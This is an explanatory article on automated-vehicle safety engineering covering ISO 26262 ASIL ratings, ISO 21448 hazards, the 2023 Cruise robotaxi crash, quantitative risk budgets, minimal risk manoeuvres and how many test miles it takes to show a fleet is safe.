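The fault tolerant time interval is how long a fault can be present before a hazardous event occurs. The system has to detect the fault and reach the safe state within that time. Becker and colleagues put typical intervals for brakes at 150 to 250 milliseconds. In the motorway example, even if the brakes reached full force instantly, the car would lose only about 6 km/h in 200 milliseconds, and the driver behind would have plenty of time to adjust. After one second, the car would have lost 29 km/h.

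Engineers then derive the functional safety requirements. Becker and colleagues, for example, require that when two parts back each other up, a power failure in one must not cut the power to the other. Schildbach explains that each requirement inherits the highest ASIL of the goals it serves. If two sufficiently independent parts could each fulfil the requirement alone, the standard allows a lower ASIL for each.

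### Where the probability of failure comes in

The three ratings leave out one part of the probability of harm, which is how often the system fails. In the simplest model, one can write:

rate of harm = failure rate × share of driving time in the situation × share of cases in which nobody avoids the harm

Severity indicates how bad the harm is. Exposure and controllability correspond roughly to the last two factors. The engineers may not have designed the system yet, so they cannot know its failure rate. The ASIL sets a target for that rate.

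For hardware, this target is a number. Texas Instruments (2020), a chip maker, lists the values from the standard, with none for ASIL A.

| ASIL | Highest rate of random hardware failures that violate the goal | Minimum share of faults that cannot violate the goal on their own | Minimum share of the remaining faults that do not stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 in 100 million hours | 99% | 90% |
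| C | 1 in 10 million hours | 97% | 80% |
| B | 1 in 10 million hours | 90% | 60% |

The last column matters because a broken backup does no harm by itself, but it leaves the car unprotected if the main part fails later.

Suppose random faults that could cause unwanted braking occur in a brake controller once in a million hours. A monitor that catches 99% of them reduces the rate of dangerous failures to one in 100 million hours, just enough to meet the limit for ASIL D. In practice the controller needs a lower rate, because failures in sensors, valves and wiring count toward the same limit.

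If a million cars each drive 400 hours a year and their brakes just meet the ASIL D target, hardware faults will cause about four cases of unwanted hard braking a year. If the cars spend 20% of their time in dense motorway traffic and the driver behind fails to avoid a crash half the time, there will be about 0.4 rear-end crashes a year in that traffic.

The target also explains why exposure affects the ASIL. An event in a situation that is ten times rarer might drop from ASIL D to ASIL C. The hardware may then fail ten times as often for the same expected harm. This balance is only approximate, since ASIL B and C have the same target failure rate.

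The targets alone are not strict enough to make a whole car safe. At an average of 40 mph, a car covers four billion miles in 100 million hours. If every violation of an ASIL D goal killed someone, one goal would account for 0.025 deaths per 100 million miles, and 44 such goals would match the 2025 American death rate of 1.10. Most violations would kill nobody, and Schildbach says that systems developed under the standard perform far better than the targets. But he thinks the stated failure rates are generally too high for the public to accept in automated vehicles.

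In the 2018 edition, the target applies to an average over the item's operating life, a measure that reliability engineers did not commonly use, according to *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018). A part could therefore exceed the target late in its life if it was far enough below it when new. Engineers can also evaluate each possible cause of a violation separately instead of calculating a total. Infineon, another chip maker, describes both methods and uses the numerical one.

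### Why software has no such number

Hardware wears out or breaks at random, so engineers can estimate a failure rate from many identical parts. Software doesn't wear out, and Schildbach explains that its faults usually come from mistakes in the requirements or the code. If a programmer has mixed up two variables, for example, the program gives the wrong result every time the same conditions arise, in every car with that version.

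Redundancy and testing also work less well for software than for hardware. A second copy of a chip protects against a random fault in the first, but a second copy of a program has the same bug. Even programs written by separate teams tend to contain the same errors. Testers cannot try every combination of inputs. For these reasons, ISO 26262 regulates how engineers develop software and sets no failure rate for it.

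The ASIL determines how strict this process is. According to Khastgir and colleagues, the standard highly recommends testing each software unit against its requirements at every ASIL. It recommends injecting faults to see how the unit reacts for ASIL A to C, and highly recommends this for ASIL D. It also highly recommends comparing the code's output with the design model's output for ASIL C and D.

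For software that has already been in use for a long time, Schildbach describes a "proven in use" argument that can replace the development process if its record contains few enough incidents. For ASIL D the limit is one incident per billion hours. A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year would need two and a half years to accumulate that many hours, so this argument is rarely available for a new system.

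Process requirements are harder to apply to machine learning, which automated vehicles use to recognize objects. Nobody writes a full specification of what a pedestrian looks like, because the system learns it from examples. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale et al., 2020) cites an earlier assessment that about 40% of ISO 26262's software safety methods do not apply to such models. An ASIL D label on a learned pedestrian detector therefore means less than it does on conventional brake software.

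### How reliable the ratings are

All these requirements depend on three ratings that people choose by judgement. Khastgir and colleagues tested how well experts agree on them. They gave 12 functional safety practitioners from North America and Europe a description of a small driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. In each of four rounds, three groups of four rated two events, the pod driving into a pedestrian or cyclist and the pod braking without reason. Some members changed groups between rounds. Before the third round, the researchers handed out rules for choosing severity and controllability from values such as speed and distance.

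| Round | Rules | Pod hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes without reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different results | Three different results |
| 4 | Yes | No full agreement | A, A, A |

In round 2, one group thought ordinary quality procedures were enough for an event that the other two rated ASIL C. The groups reached the same ASIL in the last round, but this was partly luck, because one group rated the severity of the braking S2 and the others rated it S1.

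The researchers wrote no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but exposure varied more than the other ratings for the collision event. The groups attributed this to differences in experience, training and culture, and in their assumptions about the situation.

This small study cannot show whether the rules helped. By the fourth round the participants had discussed the same two events three times, so they might have converged without the rules. The pod also had no driver, which makes controllability harder to rate than in an ordinary car. But the disagreement in the early rounds is hard to dismiss, because eight of the 12 participants had joined international committee discussions on ISO 26262.

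Analysts can also disagree about ratings for ordinary cars. Becker and colleagues could not agree on controllability for a car that accelerates by itself in heavy traffic at high speed. One analyst chose C2 and another C3. The ASIL depends on the sum of the severity, exposure and controllability class numbers, so a difference of one class in any rating can change the ASIL by one level. Becker and colleagues published the hazard as ASIL C with a footnote about the disagreement.

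The German carmakers' association VDA publishes a catalogue of driving situations with exposure classes. SAE International's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) gives a method for classifying hazards and example results, but only for collisions that systems controlling the car's motion might cause.

Khastgir and colleagues also point out that a higher ASIL costs more to develop, so carmakers have a reason to prefer lower ones. An engineer can get a lower rating by describing the situation more narrowly. "Driving on a motorway in traffic" is E4, but "driving on a motorway in traffic, in heavy rain, at dusk, just after a lane change" might be E2, and the ASIL for the same braking fault would then fall from D to B. *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) warns against analyzing situations in such fine detail for this reason.

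Even when everyone rates honestly, events in rare situations get low ASILs. An event in an E1 situation can score at most 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, which is ASIL A, even if it is certain to kill. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) describes this problem in a system that makes emergency manoeuvres to avoid collisions. Because such emergencies are rare, some of the events were rated ASIL A or QM, and the analysts concluded that they could not use the ASILs to settle the system's safety goals. The same could happen with the many individually rare hazards of city driving.

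The procedure also tends to treat one failure at a time. Becker and colleagues rated unintended swerving only ASIL B for the brakes because they assumed the driver could still steer. The same hazard might get a higher rating for the steering system. Kemmann, in a dissertation on the standard's risk assessment, shows that ignoring simultaneous failures leads to insufficient safety goals. For example, a car that unintentionally brakes hard on a motorway while its brake lights are out is more dangerous than separate ratings of the two faults would suggest.

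Engineers have begun to study whether language models could do some of this work. *SAFARI* (2026) tests several models on real hazard analyses from industry, including the ratings, ASILs, safety goals and time intervals. According to the paper, the ratings in earlier research still depended on expert judgement. A model that perfectly reproduced one company's ratings would also reproduce that company's assumptions, which other experts might not share.

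## Safety goals for a vehicle without a driver

Suppose a steering fault makes a car drift slowly out of its lane at 120 km/h on a motorway. A crash could kill someone, so the severity is S3, and people use motorways so often that the exposure is E4. Most drivers would notice the drift and steer back. If between 90% and 99% of drivers did so, controllability would be C2, the ratings would add up to 9, and the goal of staying in the lane would get ASIL C. Without a driver to correct the drift, controllability becomes C3, the ratings add up to 10, and the goal gets ASIL D.

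### Controllability when nobody can take over

Schildbach expects the controllability rating to rise to C3 in general from level 3 upwards, because the person on board may be blind or never have learned to drive. The ASIL then depends only on severity and exposure. Ordinary quality management is enough for nine of the 12 combinations of severity and exposure at C1, but for only three at C3.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes how BMW developed its first level 3 system, shows how much a driver contributes to safety in an ordinary car. A faulty lane-keeping assistant could turn the wheel so hard that no driver could hold it, so engineers add a simple steering-force limiter developed to ASIL D. Drivers can correct the weaker errors that get past the limiter, so one failure to keep the lane every 1,000 hours might be acceptable. If a million cars each drove 400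 hours a year, drivers would correct 400,000 such failures annually. Without drivers, many of these failures could end in a crash, so the cameras and software that locate the lane would have to be far more reliable.

Other road users can still provide some controllability by braking or stepping back. For some hazards, such as needless hard braking, they always provided most of it, so removing the driver hardly changes the rating. BMW's framework estimates the probability that a hazardous behaviour leads to a collision and converts it into a controllability class. If a robotaxi pulled out too slowly and simulations showed that other drivers avoided a collision in 95 of 100 cases, the rating would be C2.

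Other road users get no warning that a robotaxi has failed, and some of them, such as small children, cannot react in time. A manufacturer that relies on other road users to react also makes them responsible for part of its car's safety. Koopman and Widen call controllability "potentially problematic" for vehicles without a crew but do not propose a replacement. Without good evidence that other people will react in time, C3 is the prudent controllability rating.

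A vehicle without a driver cannot use the simplest safe state, in which a faulty function switches itself off and the driver continues without it. Schildbach points out that an automated vehicle has to keep working after a fault. It must steer and monitor the road even while stopping, which takes 14 seconds and nearly 200 metres from 100 km/h with gentle braking at 2 m/s².

Exposure changes too, because it depends partly on the car's driving decisions. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, give the example of a fault that limits braking to 4 m/s² on dry road. With a human driver, engineers can ask how often people need to brake harder than that. An automated car that has detected the fault can slow down so that it rarely needs to. At 35 km/h, its braking distance is about the same as that of a car travelling at 50 km/h with brakes twice as strong. If engineers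 rate exposure first and design the driving behaviour afterwards, they risk circular reasoning, because the behaviour affects the exposure.

### Hazards in a system that works as designed

The other difficulty is that analysis under ISO 26262 identifies departures from the design intent. BMW's framework uses potholes as an example. If the item definition requires the car to slow down on bad road surfaces, a failure to slow down is a malfunction, and engineers will write a safety goal for it. If nobody thought of potholes, a car that hits one at full speed still meets its specification, and the analysis produces no safety goal.

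Even a good specification may be impossible to meet every time. Suppose the system must detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre. No current perception system can do this with certainty, so testers who look long enough will always find a violation. ISO 26262 calls for engineers to resolve every error they find, which makes sense for a software bug but not for a detector that will inevitably miss someone.

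ISO 21448 describes such problems with two terms. A *functional insufficiency* is either an incomplete specification, as in the pothole example, or a performance insufficiency, which is a limit on what the system can technically do. A *triggering condition* is a circumstance in which the insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour. For example, a camera's trouble with low contrast is a performance insufficiency, and a pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk is a triggering condition. Every car in the fleet may have this weakness without anyone noticing until a triggering condition occurs.

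The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian in daylight, for whom the car stops in every test | A pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk, whom the camera misses in tests |
| Unknown | A pedestrian in a carnival costume, whom the camera would recognize although nobody has tried it | A pedestrian carrying a large mirror, whom the camera would miss and nobody has thought of |

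Developers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by improving the camera, making the car drive more slowly at dusk or excluding dusk from the ODD. They search for unknown ones in simulation and on the road, then work on those they find. Nobody can count the unknown ones directly, so developers have to estimate when few enough remain.

ISO 21448 does not assign ASILs to these hazards. The developer uses the acceptance criterion and derives validation targets from it. For needless braking, a safety goal with an ASIL limits how hard the car may brake, and the acceptance criterion limits how often it may brake needlessly.

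An automated vehicle needs both, and researchers disagree about whether to separate them. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) proposes separate goals for functional safety, SOTIF, ethics and social expectations, and traffic law. BMW's framework uses one list of hazardous behaviours regardless of cause, because a programming error, a flipped bit in memory and a misread object can all make the car brake for no reason. According to the framework, separate analyses duplicate work and can leave problems that no team feels responsible for. It also criticizes ISO 21448 for asking developers to break down the criterion for the whole vehicle into requirements for its parts without explaining how.

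### The Cruise crash of October 2023

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman crossed a street in San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed in front of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and then stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan hit her at 35 km/h and threw her into the path of the robotaxi. The Nissan's human driver fled. The robotaxi hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped with her underneath. It then started again and dragged her about 6 metres.

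Cruise (2024) filed an investigation report by its law firm, Quinn Emanuel, with a California regulator. An engineering consultancy's technical analysis is attached. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, used both to reconstruct the sequence, with times relative to the robotaxi's impact:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 s | The pedestrian crosses the robotaxi's lane while the car speeds up from 9 to 22 km/h |
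| −4.8 s | The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider this possibility |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.8 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane; braking now would avoid her completely |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her, and its software classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.8 s | The car stops, and a twentieth of a second later it moves off to pull over |
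| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

The car pulled over by design, and the consultancy identified no hardware or software failure. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, the software was meant to minimize danger and disruption after a collision, in many cases by pulling out of traffic and in others by staying put. The recall covered 950 units, and NHTSA records the defect as pulling over "instead of remaining stationary" in some circumstances.

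Engineers could have written several safety goals for this car, and the crash would have violated only some of them. The example goals below are not Cruise's own.

| Possible safety goal | In the crash |
|---|---|
| The car shall not move unless the driving system commands it | Met, because the system commanded the pullover |
| After a minor collision, the car shall clear the traffic lane | The car was carrying this out |
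| The car shall slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing ahead | Violated, because it sped up while she was in its lane |
| The car shall avoid any pedestrian it can avoid by braking at once | Violated, because it braked too late |
| After a collision, the car shall not move until the system or a person knows where everyone nearby is | Violated within a twentieth of a second |

An analysis that starts from malfunctions leads naturally to the first of these goals, which would not have helped. The last goal would have prevented the dragging, and Koopman recommends a similar rule. A determined analyst could still derive the last goal using ISO 26262. Choosing to pull over when the car should have stayed where it was is arguably "unintended behaviour", and an analyst could have found this hazard with the usual technique of asking what happens if the system gives each command at the wrong time.

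However, the analyst would also have had to consider a person trapped under the car. Cruise employees called expecting the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical". A low exposure rating would have reinforced that attitude. Cruise cars had driven more than five million miles before one first injured a pedestrian in this crash. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would need 500 years to cover that distance, so the situation would get E1 at most. That means ASIL A at most, or no ASIL if the analyst considered the situation incredible.

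This rating is misleading because the function that pulls the car over operates only after a collision. Once a car has hit a pedestrian, it is quite plausible that the person is underneath. Engineers who analyzed the pullover separately, assuming a collision had already happened, would probably have taken the risk more seriously.

ISO 21448 fits the crash better. The car's body blocked the lidar's view of the pedestrian near the bumper, which is a performance insufficiency, and an impact that left her there was the triggering condition. The specification also seems to have been incomplete, since nothing made the car wait after it lost track of someone who had just been hit. But the standard would have helped only if somebody had found the scenario, which is much easier after the crash. Koopman advises developers against dropping scenarios from a methodical analysis because they personally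 find them unreasonable.

The crash also tests whether remote staff can provide controllability. Cruise's remote assistance centre connected to the car within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over by then, so an operator could have prevented the dragging only if the car had waited for one.

### A risk budget for the whole driving task

Warg and colleagues, who work at a Swedish research institute and at companies developing automated vehicles, propose deriving safety goals from a "quantitative risk norm" instead of from hazards and situations. An automated vehicle can meet a practically unlimited number of situations, so nobody can show that a list of them is complete. The risk norm is a budget that limits how often each class of harm may occur, including classes without injury, such as dented bodywork or a frightened pedestrian who has to jump aside.

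Engineers then divide everything that could go wrong into incident types, such as collisions with pedestrians or cyclists below 10 km/h. Each type must be separate from the others, and together they must cover every possible incident. Each type becomes one safety goal with a maximum frequency. The frequencies have to satisfy a condition for every class of harm:

f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ ≤ the limit for that class

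Here f₁ is how often incidents of the first type cause that class of harm, and so on.

The following budget uses invented numbers throughout, per 100 million hours of driving.

| Incident type | Incidents allowed | Slight injuries | Severe injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a pedestrian or cyclist below 10 km/h | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Hits a pedestrian or cyclist at 10 km/h or more | 20 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
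| Hits another vehicle or an object | 500 | 200 | 20 | 2 |
| Everything else | 200 | 60 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | | 338 | 66 | 5 |
| Limit | | 400 | 60 | 5 |

If the cars average 30 mph, the limit of five deaths is about a sixth of the latest American rate. The budget meets this limit and the one for slight injuries but exceeds the limit for severe injuries by six. The engineers could solve this by cutting the allowance for slow collisions with pedestrians and cyclists from 100 to 80, which would reduce the severe injuries in that row from 30 to 24. The safety goal would then be to keep such collisions below 80 per 100 million hours, whether the cause is a broken sensor, a software bug or a pedestrian the camera missed.

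*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) breaks such a goal down into a maximum probability of impact per encounter. The 20 faster collisions in the budget amount to one every five million hours. If someone steps into the car's path once every 50 hours in a city, the car may hit at most one in 100,000 of these people. If this happens only once every 50,000 hours on motorways, the limit there is one in 100.

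Warg and colleagues argue that redundant parts can reach such a level even if none of them is very reliable alone. Suppose a car brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian, and each sensor misses one in 600. If the misses are independent, the car fails to brake about once in 120,000 encounters. But fog can impair several sensors at once, and the car would then fail much more often.

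#### What the budget leaves unsolved

The norm is complete only in the sense that every incident belongs to some type. The system's designers still have to show that each type is rare enough, and to do that they need to think of dangerous situations. Warg and colleagues accept that much of the complexity moves from writing the goals to designing the system.

The Cruise crash shows how this could go wrong. The budget would cover it as a collision with a pedestrian at 10 km/h or more. However, the estimated injuries for that type depend on impact speed, and data from ordinary collisions would be of little use for estimating the injuries from being dragged afterwards. Warg and colleagues also tentatively assume that they can treat an incident with more than two parties as the sum of several two-party incidents. In San Francisco, the robotaxi's collision followed directly from the Nissan's, and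 a model that treated them as unrelated would have missed the danger.

The norm also raises ethical problems. A manufacturer could meet the limit on deaths even if every victim were a child, which Warg and colleagues say would hardly be acceptable. They also expect controversy over a document that states how many people a company's cars may kill, but answer that existing standards allow deaths too, only less openly. The norm would state the level of acceptable risk, which Salem and colleagues complain that ISO 26262 never does, but its inventors leave the numbers to politics, customers and the state of the art.

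### How later work uses the idea

ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, bases its approach on general safety principles and "top-level safety objectives". In the part on defining safety requirements, one example solution combines a quantitative risk acceptance criterion with a classification of incidents, much like the norm of Warg and colleagues. A company can also derive its requirements in another way.

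BMW's framework also starts from a limit for the whole vehicle but divides it among hazard scenarios, such as another car cutting in, instead of incident types. For each scenario, engineers can accept the risk if it is only a small fraction of the vehicle's limit, change the product to make the scenario rarer or less harmful, or write a top-level safety requirement, BMW's equivalent of a safety goal. Changing the product is usually the most effective option, but excluding dangerous roads from the ODD can make a comparison with human drivers stricter, because they also crash less often on the roads that remain.

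Contrary to Warg and colleagues, the framework states that no known method can be claimed to find every hazard, and it keeps ASILs, partly because software has no accepted failure rate. A limit of one failure in 100 million hours is of little use for a program if nobody can show that the program meets it. Warg and colleagues would still accept ISO 26262's development process as evidence about software, so the practical difference may be small.

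Others want the car to apply the budget while it drives. Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, in *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, describe a system that estimates the probability of each consequence, compares it with the norm and adjusts the car's driving to meet the norm. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* similarly turns the car's abilities and the external conditions into limits on its decisions. A car with weak brakes on a wet road would then slow down without a separate safety goal for that combination. This works only if the estimates are right. The Cruise car's software had misjudged the collision, so a risk calculation based on the same information would probably have allowed the pullover too.

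### Recognizing the edge of the ODD

Every budget and safety goal is based on the conditions engineers used in their calculations, so a driverless car also needs a safety goal of detecting when it leaves its operational design domain (ODD).

This is fairly easy for conditions that a sensor can measure. BMW's framework gives the example of a traffic-jam system that hands control back to the driver in rain, before roadworks or when the jam clears, and stops in its lane if the driver does not respond. A level 4 car has to manage all of this without a driver, including sudden heavy rain that was not forecast.

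Unforeseen conditions are much harder. Koopman and Widen explain that a machine-learning system may not recognize that something is new if it never learned from its training data that the difference matters. If the data contained too few people in yellow clothing, the system might not recognize a construction worker directing traffic, or might not detect a person at all. The car would then be outside the conditions it can handle, even though it passed every check on weather, speed and location.

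In *Automated vehicles: Challenging transition from Minimal Risk Condition*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) listed nearly 30 reasons why a car might have to stop. They grouped them into driving failures within the ODD, arrival at its limits, and events that the designers did not consider. They worked through five of the reasons with small groups of experts and found that, in some cases, the car would have kept driving in violation of traffic rules or outside the conditions it was designed for. Because this was a brainstorming exercise, it cannot show how often that would happen, but it led them to ask whether someone outside the car needs to monitor it continuously.

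### When stopping is dangerous

A car that has reached its limits is supposed to carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre" and end in a minimal risk condition. In a note to its definition, ISO says the condition "integrates the meaning of avoidance of unreasonable risk". Koopman reads the term more sceptically, as a stable stop that need not have the lowest possible risk. Kröger and Brettin also think the stopped car may still be in unacceptable danger. If ISO's note is taken literally, a stop that leaves an unreasonable risk is not a minimal risk condition, and a manufacturer could not claim success just because the car had stopped.

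The danger of a stopped car depends on where it stands and for how long. In an invented example, a car stops in a motorway lane used by 1,500 vehicles an hour, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting it. After 20 minutes, 500 vehicles have passed and the chance of a crash is about 0.5%. If creeping to the hard shoulder carries a risk of 0.1%, the car should move. On a quiet street, 100 vehicles might pass in the same time, each with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it. The risk of staying would be only 0.01%, so the car should stay.

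Driving on and staying stopped can both be unacceptable, for example if the car's steering is damaged and it stands in a fast lane. Kröger and Brettin suggest that the developer should prevent this by restricting the operational design domain (ODD) to places where a stop can end in an acceptable state. A car might then have to avoid a long tunnel without a hard shoulder, even if it is able to drive through it.

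Steering is sometimes a better way to avoid a collision than stopping. In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) ran 1,880 simulations of an emergency at a T-junction. Manoeuvres that included steering avoided the collision in 81% of cases and reduced the average impact speed from 18.9 km/h with braking alone to 9.0 km/h. The simulations covered only one type of junction, but they show that a goal such as "brake to a stop when in danger" could rule out a safer response.

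The manoeuvre itself can also cause harm, as it did in San Francisco. EU rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause has gone. Kröger and Brettin note that ISO 23793-1, a standard on such manoeuvres, always requires human involvement before the vehicle resumes its trip. The Cruise car had braked in an emergency but had not yet reached its minimal risk condition, and it dragged the pedestrian while trying to get there. A requirement for human involvement would have kept the car in place only if it had also applied to that first stop.

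## Safety validation: checking that the goals are right and met

The Cruise car did what its software was designed to do, so testing it against its design would have found nothing wrong. Engineers also have to check whether the design's goals are good enough, and ISO 26262 makes this part of safety validation. The 2018 edition, quoted in CCAM Taxonomy's *Safety validation* (2024), defines this as assurance, based on "examination and tests", that a vehicle's safety goals "are adequate and have been achieved with a sufficient level of integrity".

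Engineers therefore have to check whether the car achieves each goal, and also whether people would be safe if it did. One goal might be that a car shall not brake more than 2 m/s² harder than requested. To show that the car achieves this goal, engineers can inject faults into the brake controller and measure the deceleration. To show that the goal is adequate, they have to find out whether the drivers behind can cope with 2 m/s² of extra braking. Only the second check could reveal that the goal must also limit the total loss of speed.

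The "level of integrity" presumably refers to the ASIL, so an ASIL D goal needs stronger evidence than an ASIL A goal. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) quotes an older wording of the definition, which lacks this phrase and has "sufficient" where the 2018 edition has "adequate".

Under ISO 26262, validation is the last phase of developing the system. According to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development*, engineers install the item in a complete vehicle and run a test procedure with a pass/fail criterion for every safety goal. A carmaker that sells a model in many versions can test one representative version instead of all of them, choosing the one in which a fault would have the worst effects.

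This procedure is much better at checking whether the safety goals are achieved than whether they are adequate, because testing every listed goal cannot show that a goal is missing.

### A police officer at a green light

Verification is the narrower check that a system meets its written requirements. The two are easy to confuse because both involve testing the car.

Suppose a robotaxi must, among other things, stop at red lights, drive on at green when the junction is clear, and keep at least 1.5 metres from pedestrians. It passes thousands of tests of each requirement. One day, a police officer is directing traffic at a junction because of an accident. The robotaxi's light is green, but the officer raises a hand to stop its lane. The car recognizes the officer only as a pedestrian, sees that the way ahead is clear, and drives past two metres away, into the path of the cross traffic that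 the officer has just waved through.

The car meets every written requirement, so it passes verification. It should fail validation, because nobody wrote a requirement to obey the officer. But an engineer who validated only the safety goals from ISO 26262 might pass the car, because those goals address malfunctions and nothing malfunctioned.

Koopman and Widen describe a similar real crash. A robotaxi was following an articulated bus and detected both halves, but its tracking software used only the front half and ignored the back half, so the car ran into it. A requirement to detect buses would not have prevented the crash.

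ISO 21448 covers such cases. Developers mainly use verification for hazardous scenarios they already know about. For unknown ones, such as the one with the officer, the standard recommends exploring real traffic and testing fleets over long periods.

### From an acceptance criterion to a validation target

An acceptance criterion limits how often harm may happen once the cars are on the road. A validation target specifies how much evidence the developer needs before claiming that the system meets this limit. Betschinske and colleagues describe a five-step model for getting from the criterion to the target in ISO 21448. Their main example is an automatic emergency brake that sometimes brakes for no reason.

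1. The developer identifies a hazardous behaviour. It can drop the behaviour if each resulting hazard is either generally controllable or harmless. Needless braking stays in, because it can cause rear-end collisions.
2. The developer chooses a benchmark to compare the system with, here the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause.
3. It turns the benchmark into an acceptance criterion, in this example at most one needless braking every two million miles. The developer can adjust the figure to allow for human collisions that followed justified braking.
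4. It chooses test methods and derives a validation target for each, with a clear pass or fail result.
5. It runs the tests and compares the results with the targets.

For test driving, the fourth step uses a formula from an annex to the standard:

distance = −ln(α) / A

Here A is the highest acceptable rate, and α is the probability the developer will accept of a system at that limit passing by luck. If α is 5%, −ln(α) is about 3. If the limit is one needless braking event in two million miles, the test cars have to drive about six million miles without any.

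If a car brakes needlessly during the test, the test has failed. The developer cannot keep driving until the average looks better, because each extension would give an unsafe system another chance to pass. Depending on how severe the event was, engineers have to change the system and start a new test.

Even a good system can fail this test. A system that brakes needlessly only a tenth as often as the limit allows still has a 26% chance of doing so at least once in six million miles. The developer could make failure less likely by deciding in advance to tolerate one event, but the cars would then have to drive about 9.5 million miles.

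The formula assumes that the events are independent and occur at a constant average rate. The test drives also have to cover the situations the cars will meet in service. For example, six million miles on dry motorways would show little about whether a system brakes for tree shadows on country roads.

#### Shortening the test

The developer can shorten the test because most needless braking hurts nobody. Suppose another car is close behind in 20% of cases, and its driver fails to avoid a crash in 10% of those. Only one needless braking in 50 then leads to a collision, so the system may brake needlessly once every 40,000 miles. This shortens the test from six million miles to 120,000.

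Betschinske and colleagues consider this approach ready to use, but it depends on the two percentages being right. If drivers behind failed to avoid the crash in 20% of cases, the test should have been twice as long. The percentages can also change with the automated driving system, because a car that drives slowly in fast traffic may have somebody close behind it more often.

The developer can also test the dangerous situation directly. The example risk budget in the previous section allowed a robotaxi to hit at most one in 100,000 people who step into its path. By the same formula, the car would need about 300,000 such encounters without a hit. At one encounter every 50 hours, this would take 15 million hours on the road, but a developer can stage encounters on a test track or simulate them. The encounter rate is also an estimate. If the developer has 95% confidence in the rate and 95%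 in the test, confidence in the combined result is at least 90%.

### How many miles without a death?

The same formula gives a rule of thumb for any rare event. If the true rate is r per mile, the chance of no events in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So if a fleet has driven n miles without an event, its rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

In 2016, RAND applied this kind of calculation to road deaths. The United States had 32,719 deaths in 2013 over nearly three trillion miles, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles had a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death.

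The distance is about 294 million miles at NHTSA's estimated rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026. It has grown because human drivers now kill fewer people per mile.

In 2016 no company had come close to such a distance. Waymo had passed 300 million autonomous miles by late October 2026, according to Fraga's *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (2026). It is adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

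This doesn't mean that Waymo has passed the test, because the 294 million miles must be free of deaths, and each death, whoever caused it, makes the required distance longer. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately in its statistics.

| Deaths in crashes involving the fleet | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.02 per 100 million |
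|---|---|
| 0 | 294 million |
| 1 | 465 million |
| 2 | 617 million |
| 3 | 760 million |

Showing that a fleet is clearly better than human drivers takes much longer still. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate of five billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement. At its current pace, Waymo would need more than 20 years to drive that far. The paper criticizes this estimate and similar ones by Mobileye and Volvo because they rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. It proposes a method for fleets with between zero and ten fatal crashes.

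A company with a new system would need 59 years to cover 294 million miles with 100 test cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year. Waymo could drive so many miles because it was already carrying passengers. A death-free record of that length can confirm that releasing the cars was a good decision, but it comes too late to justify the release.

Regulators and standards committees cannot sensibly ask for such distances in advance. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083 suggesting that level 3 systems need about as much real test driving as current level 2 systems, although a level 3 system has no driver watching for its mistakes. They note that the usual method of deriving the distance would give an unfeasible target at higher levels of automation.

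### Why miles alone are not enough

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) called the RAND paper dated and listed reasons why a good record over many miles might still not show that a fleet is acceptably safe.

Every software update, perhaps one a week, could make earlier experience irrelevant. A fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter covers about four million in a week. With no deaths in four million miles, its operator could be confident only that the new version causes fewer than 75 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 70 times the human rate. The operator can use the older miles only if it can argue that the new version is no worse than the versions that drove them. It probably can, since it tests each release and most updates change only part of the software, but that argument depends on the tests rather than the miles.

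Changes to the roads have a similar effect. A fleet may encounter new roadworks or a new kind of electric scooter, or its owner may start a service in another city. Clubic reports that Waymo operates in 15 American cities, but Waymo's latest safety figures cover only five.

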